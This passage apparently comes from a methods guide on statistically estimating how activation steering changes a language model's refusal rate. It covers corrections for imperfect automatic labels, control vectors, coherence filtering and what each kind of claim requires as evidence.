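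Suppose the team had read 400 steered responses chosen at random. Readers find that 57.5% are refusals, and the list flags 40% of the 400. It flags 37.5% of the other 1,600. The estimate is 37.5 + (57.5 − 40) = 55%. This is lower than the readers' 57.5% because their sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of flagged responses than the other 1,600.

If the automatic labels are poor, this method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

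$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{read}})$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the list. The data determine λ, which shrinks toward zero as the list gets worse. The table shows the expected 95% margins of error in the fraud example with 400 responses read and 1,600 unread.

| Method | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.5 points | ±4.9 points |
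| Original method (λ = 1) | ±3.1 points | ±5.3 points |
| Best weight | ±2.7 points | ±4.3 points |

The list is much more useful on unsteered text. With steering, the original method does worse than ignoring the list, and even the best weight helps only a little. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is about $R^2$, the share of the variation in the human labels that the automatic labels explain. In this example, $R^2$ is about 0.80 without steering and 0.26 with it.

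Design-based supervised learning is a related method that allows some responses to have a higher chance of being read than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

$$\tilde y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(y-g)$$

$g$ is a model's prediction of the human label, based on the flag and anything else known about the response, such as its length. $R$ is 1 if someone read the response and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the reader's label, and $\pi$ is the chance that the response was chosen for reading. An unflagged steered response had a 200 in 1,240 chance, so the formula multiplies its prediction error by 6.2, the same weight as in the table of invented results. The predictions can be badly wrong without biasing the average, as long as $\pi$ is known and above zero for every response. Reading only flagged responses breaks this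 condition because $\pi$ is then zero for the unflagged ones.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as detecting misinformation, with 100 human labels for each. A language model's misinformation labels were 77.6% accurate, but when they were used uncorrected, the estimated share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 0.6% of the time. The method removed the bias, but its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so adding the model's labels improved the estimate only modestly.

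Other tests give mixed results. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but on one of four datasets it was worse than expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. In Murugaboopathy and colleagues' study of math solutions, design-based supervised learning greatly reduced the error with 200 expert labels, but with around 1,000, expert labels alone did about as well.

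For a single refusal rate, the weighted estimate is probably enough. The more complicated methods help more when a team wants to know how refusals depend on several things at once, such as steering strength, topic and length. None of these methods can fix mistakes that the human readers share.

### Controls and what they rule out

The team now has good evidence that refusals rose, but it doesn't yet know whether this vector's direction caused the increase. Controls can test other explanations.

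| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same size | Any disturbance to the activations raises the score |
| Vectors for unrelated concepts | Steering toward any concept raises the score |
| A plain instruction to refuse more often | The measures barely respond even when behavior changes |
| Matched length | Longer or shorter responses change the score |
| A held-out word list | The vector promotes only the words used to build it |
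| Removing incoherent text | Broken responses produce the difference |

Random vectors are worth testing because noise raised the count of "wait" in the backtracking study. One isn't enough, since their effects can differ. If the team tests 20, and the refusal vector is no different from a random one, the probability that it has the largest effect is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control. In a model with 1,600 activations at each position, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.025 with any particular direction, so a random vector may disturb the model much less than a vector of the same size built from real text. Vectors for unrelated concepts, such as weddings or sailing, are a stricter control.

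Asking the model for the behavior in a plain instruction tests whether the measures work at all. If readers see far more refusals when the prompt asks for them but the word count hardly rises, the word list is failing to catch them. The instruction also shows whether steering achieves anything that a prompt can't. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored prompting and steering with the same judge on 100 questions not used to build the vectors. It tried five prompts for each of 20 concepts and used the average score as the baseline, because picking the best prompt on the test questions would exaggerate how well prompting works.

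Matching steered and unsteered responses by length can introduce a new bias. If steering makes most responses longer, the steered responses that are as short as the unsteered ones are unusual and may include more refusals. It is safer to score the first 100 words of every response and report that score alongside the score for the full text. Neither score can show whether the extra length is part of the target behavior.

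The held-out list should exclude words that the team used to build the vector or choose the steering strength. Even then, the counts of synonyms could rise together without any change in refusals.

Filtering out incoherent text can also remove the behavior the team wants to study. When Robertson and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic, without steering it, the judge gave its responses an average coherence score of 46 out of 100. Self-deprecating responses averaged 48, while the averages for the other 18 concepts ranged from 60 to 92. The judge may have scored an uninterested or apologetic tone as incoherent. A filter that dropped responses scoring below 50 would probably discard many that showed the intended behavior.

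The team should therefore choose the filter in advance, apply it to both conditions, and report how many responses it removes. It can also calculate the lowest and highest refusal rates possible if the removed responses were counted. Suppose the filter removes 300 of 2,000 steered responses, and 952 of the remaining 1,700 (56%) are refusals. The rate would be 952/2,000, or 48%, if none of the removed responses were refusals, and 1,252/2,000, or 63%, if all of them were. Both are well above the unsteered rate of 30%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the filter. If the filter had removed 900 responses and 56% of the rest were refusals, the lowest possible rate would be 31%, and the filter could have produced nearly all of the difference.

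### What to report and what to claim

The report should give the full word list and scoring rule, every layer and strength tried, the raw flagged shares, and the corrected rates with their confidence intervals. It should also give how many responses people read and the list's recall and false-positive rate in each condition. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the error rates look bad, instead of searching for the most favorable correction.

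A team that can't run all of these checks can still publish a narrower claim. The table lists the minimum evidence needed for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Steering changed the output | A difference in a score chosen in advance, larger than chance would explain |
| Steering made certain words more common | The count, a breakdown by word, and checks for length and repetition |
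| The model writes about a topic more often | A held-out word list and a small labeled sample from each condition |
| The text sounds angrier | Blind ratings of tone and coherence |
| The model refuses more often | Labels for flagged and unflagged responses in each condition |
| Refusals rose by a stated amount | Weighted or corrected rates with confidence intervals at that strength |
| The model reconsiders its reasoning more | Labeled passages and a test with planted errors |
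| The effect is specific to this vector | Evidence for the effect itself, plus random vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts |
| The model is safer | Direct measures of harmful answers or actions, including under jailbreaks, and a check that the model can still do ordinary tasks |
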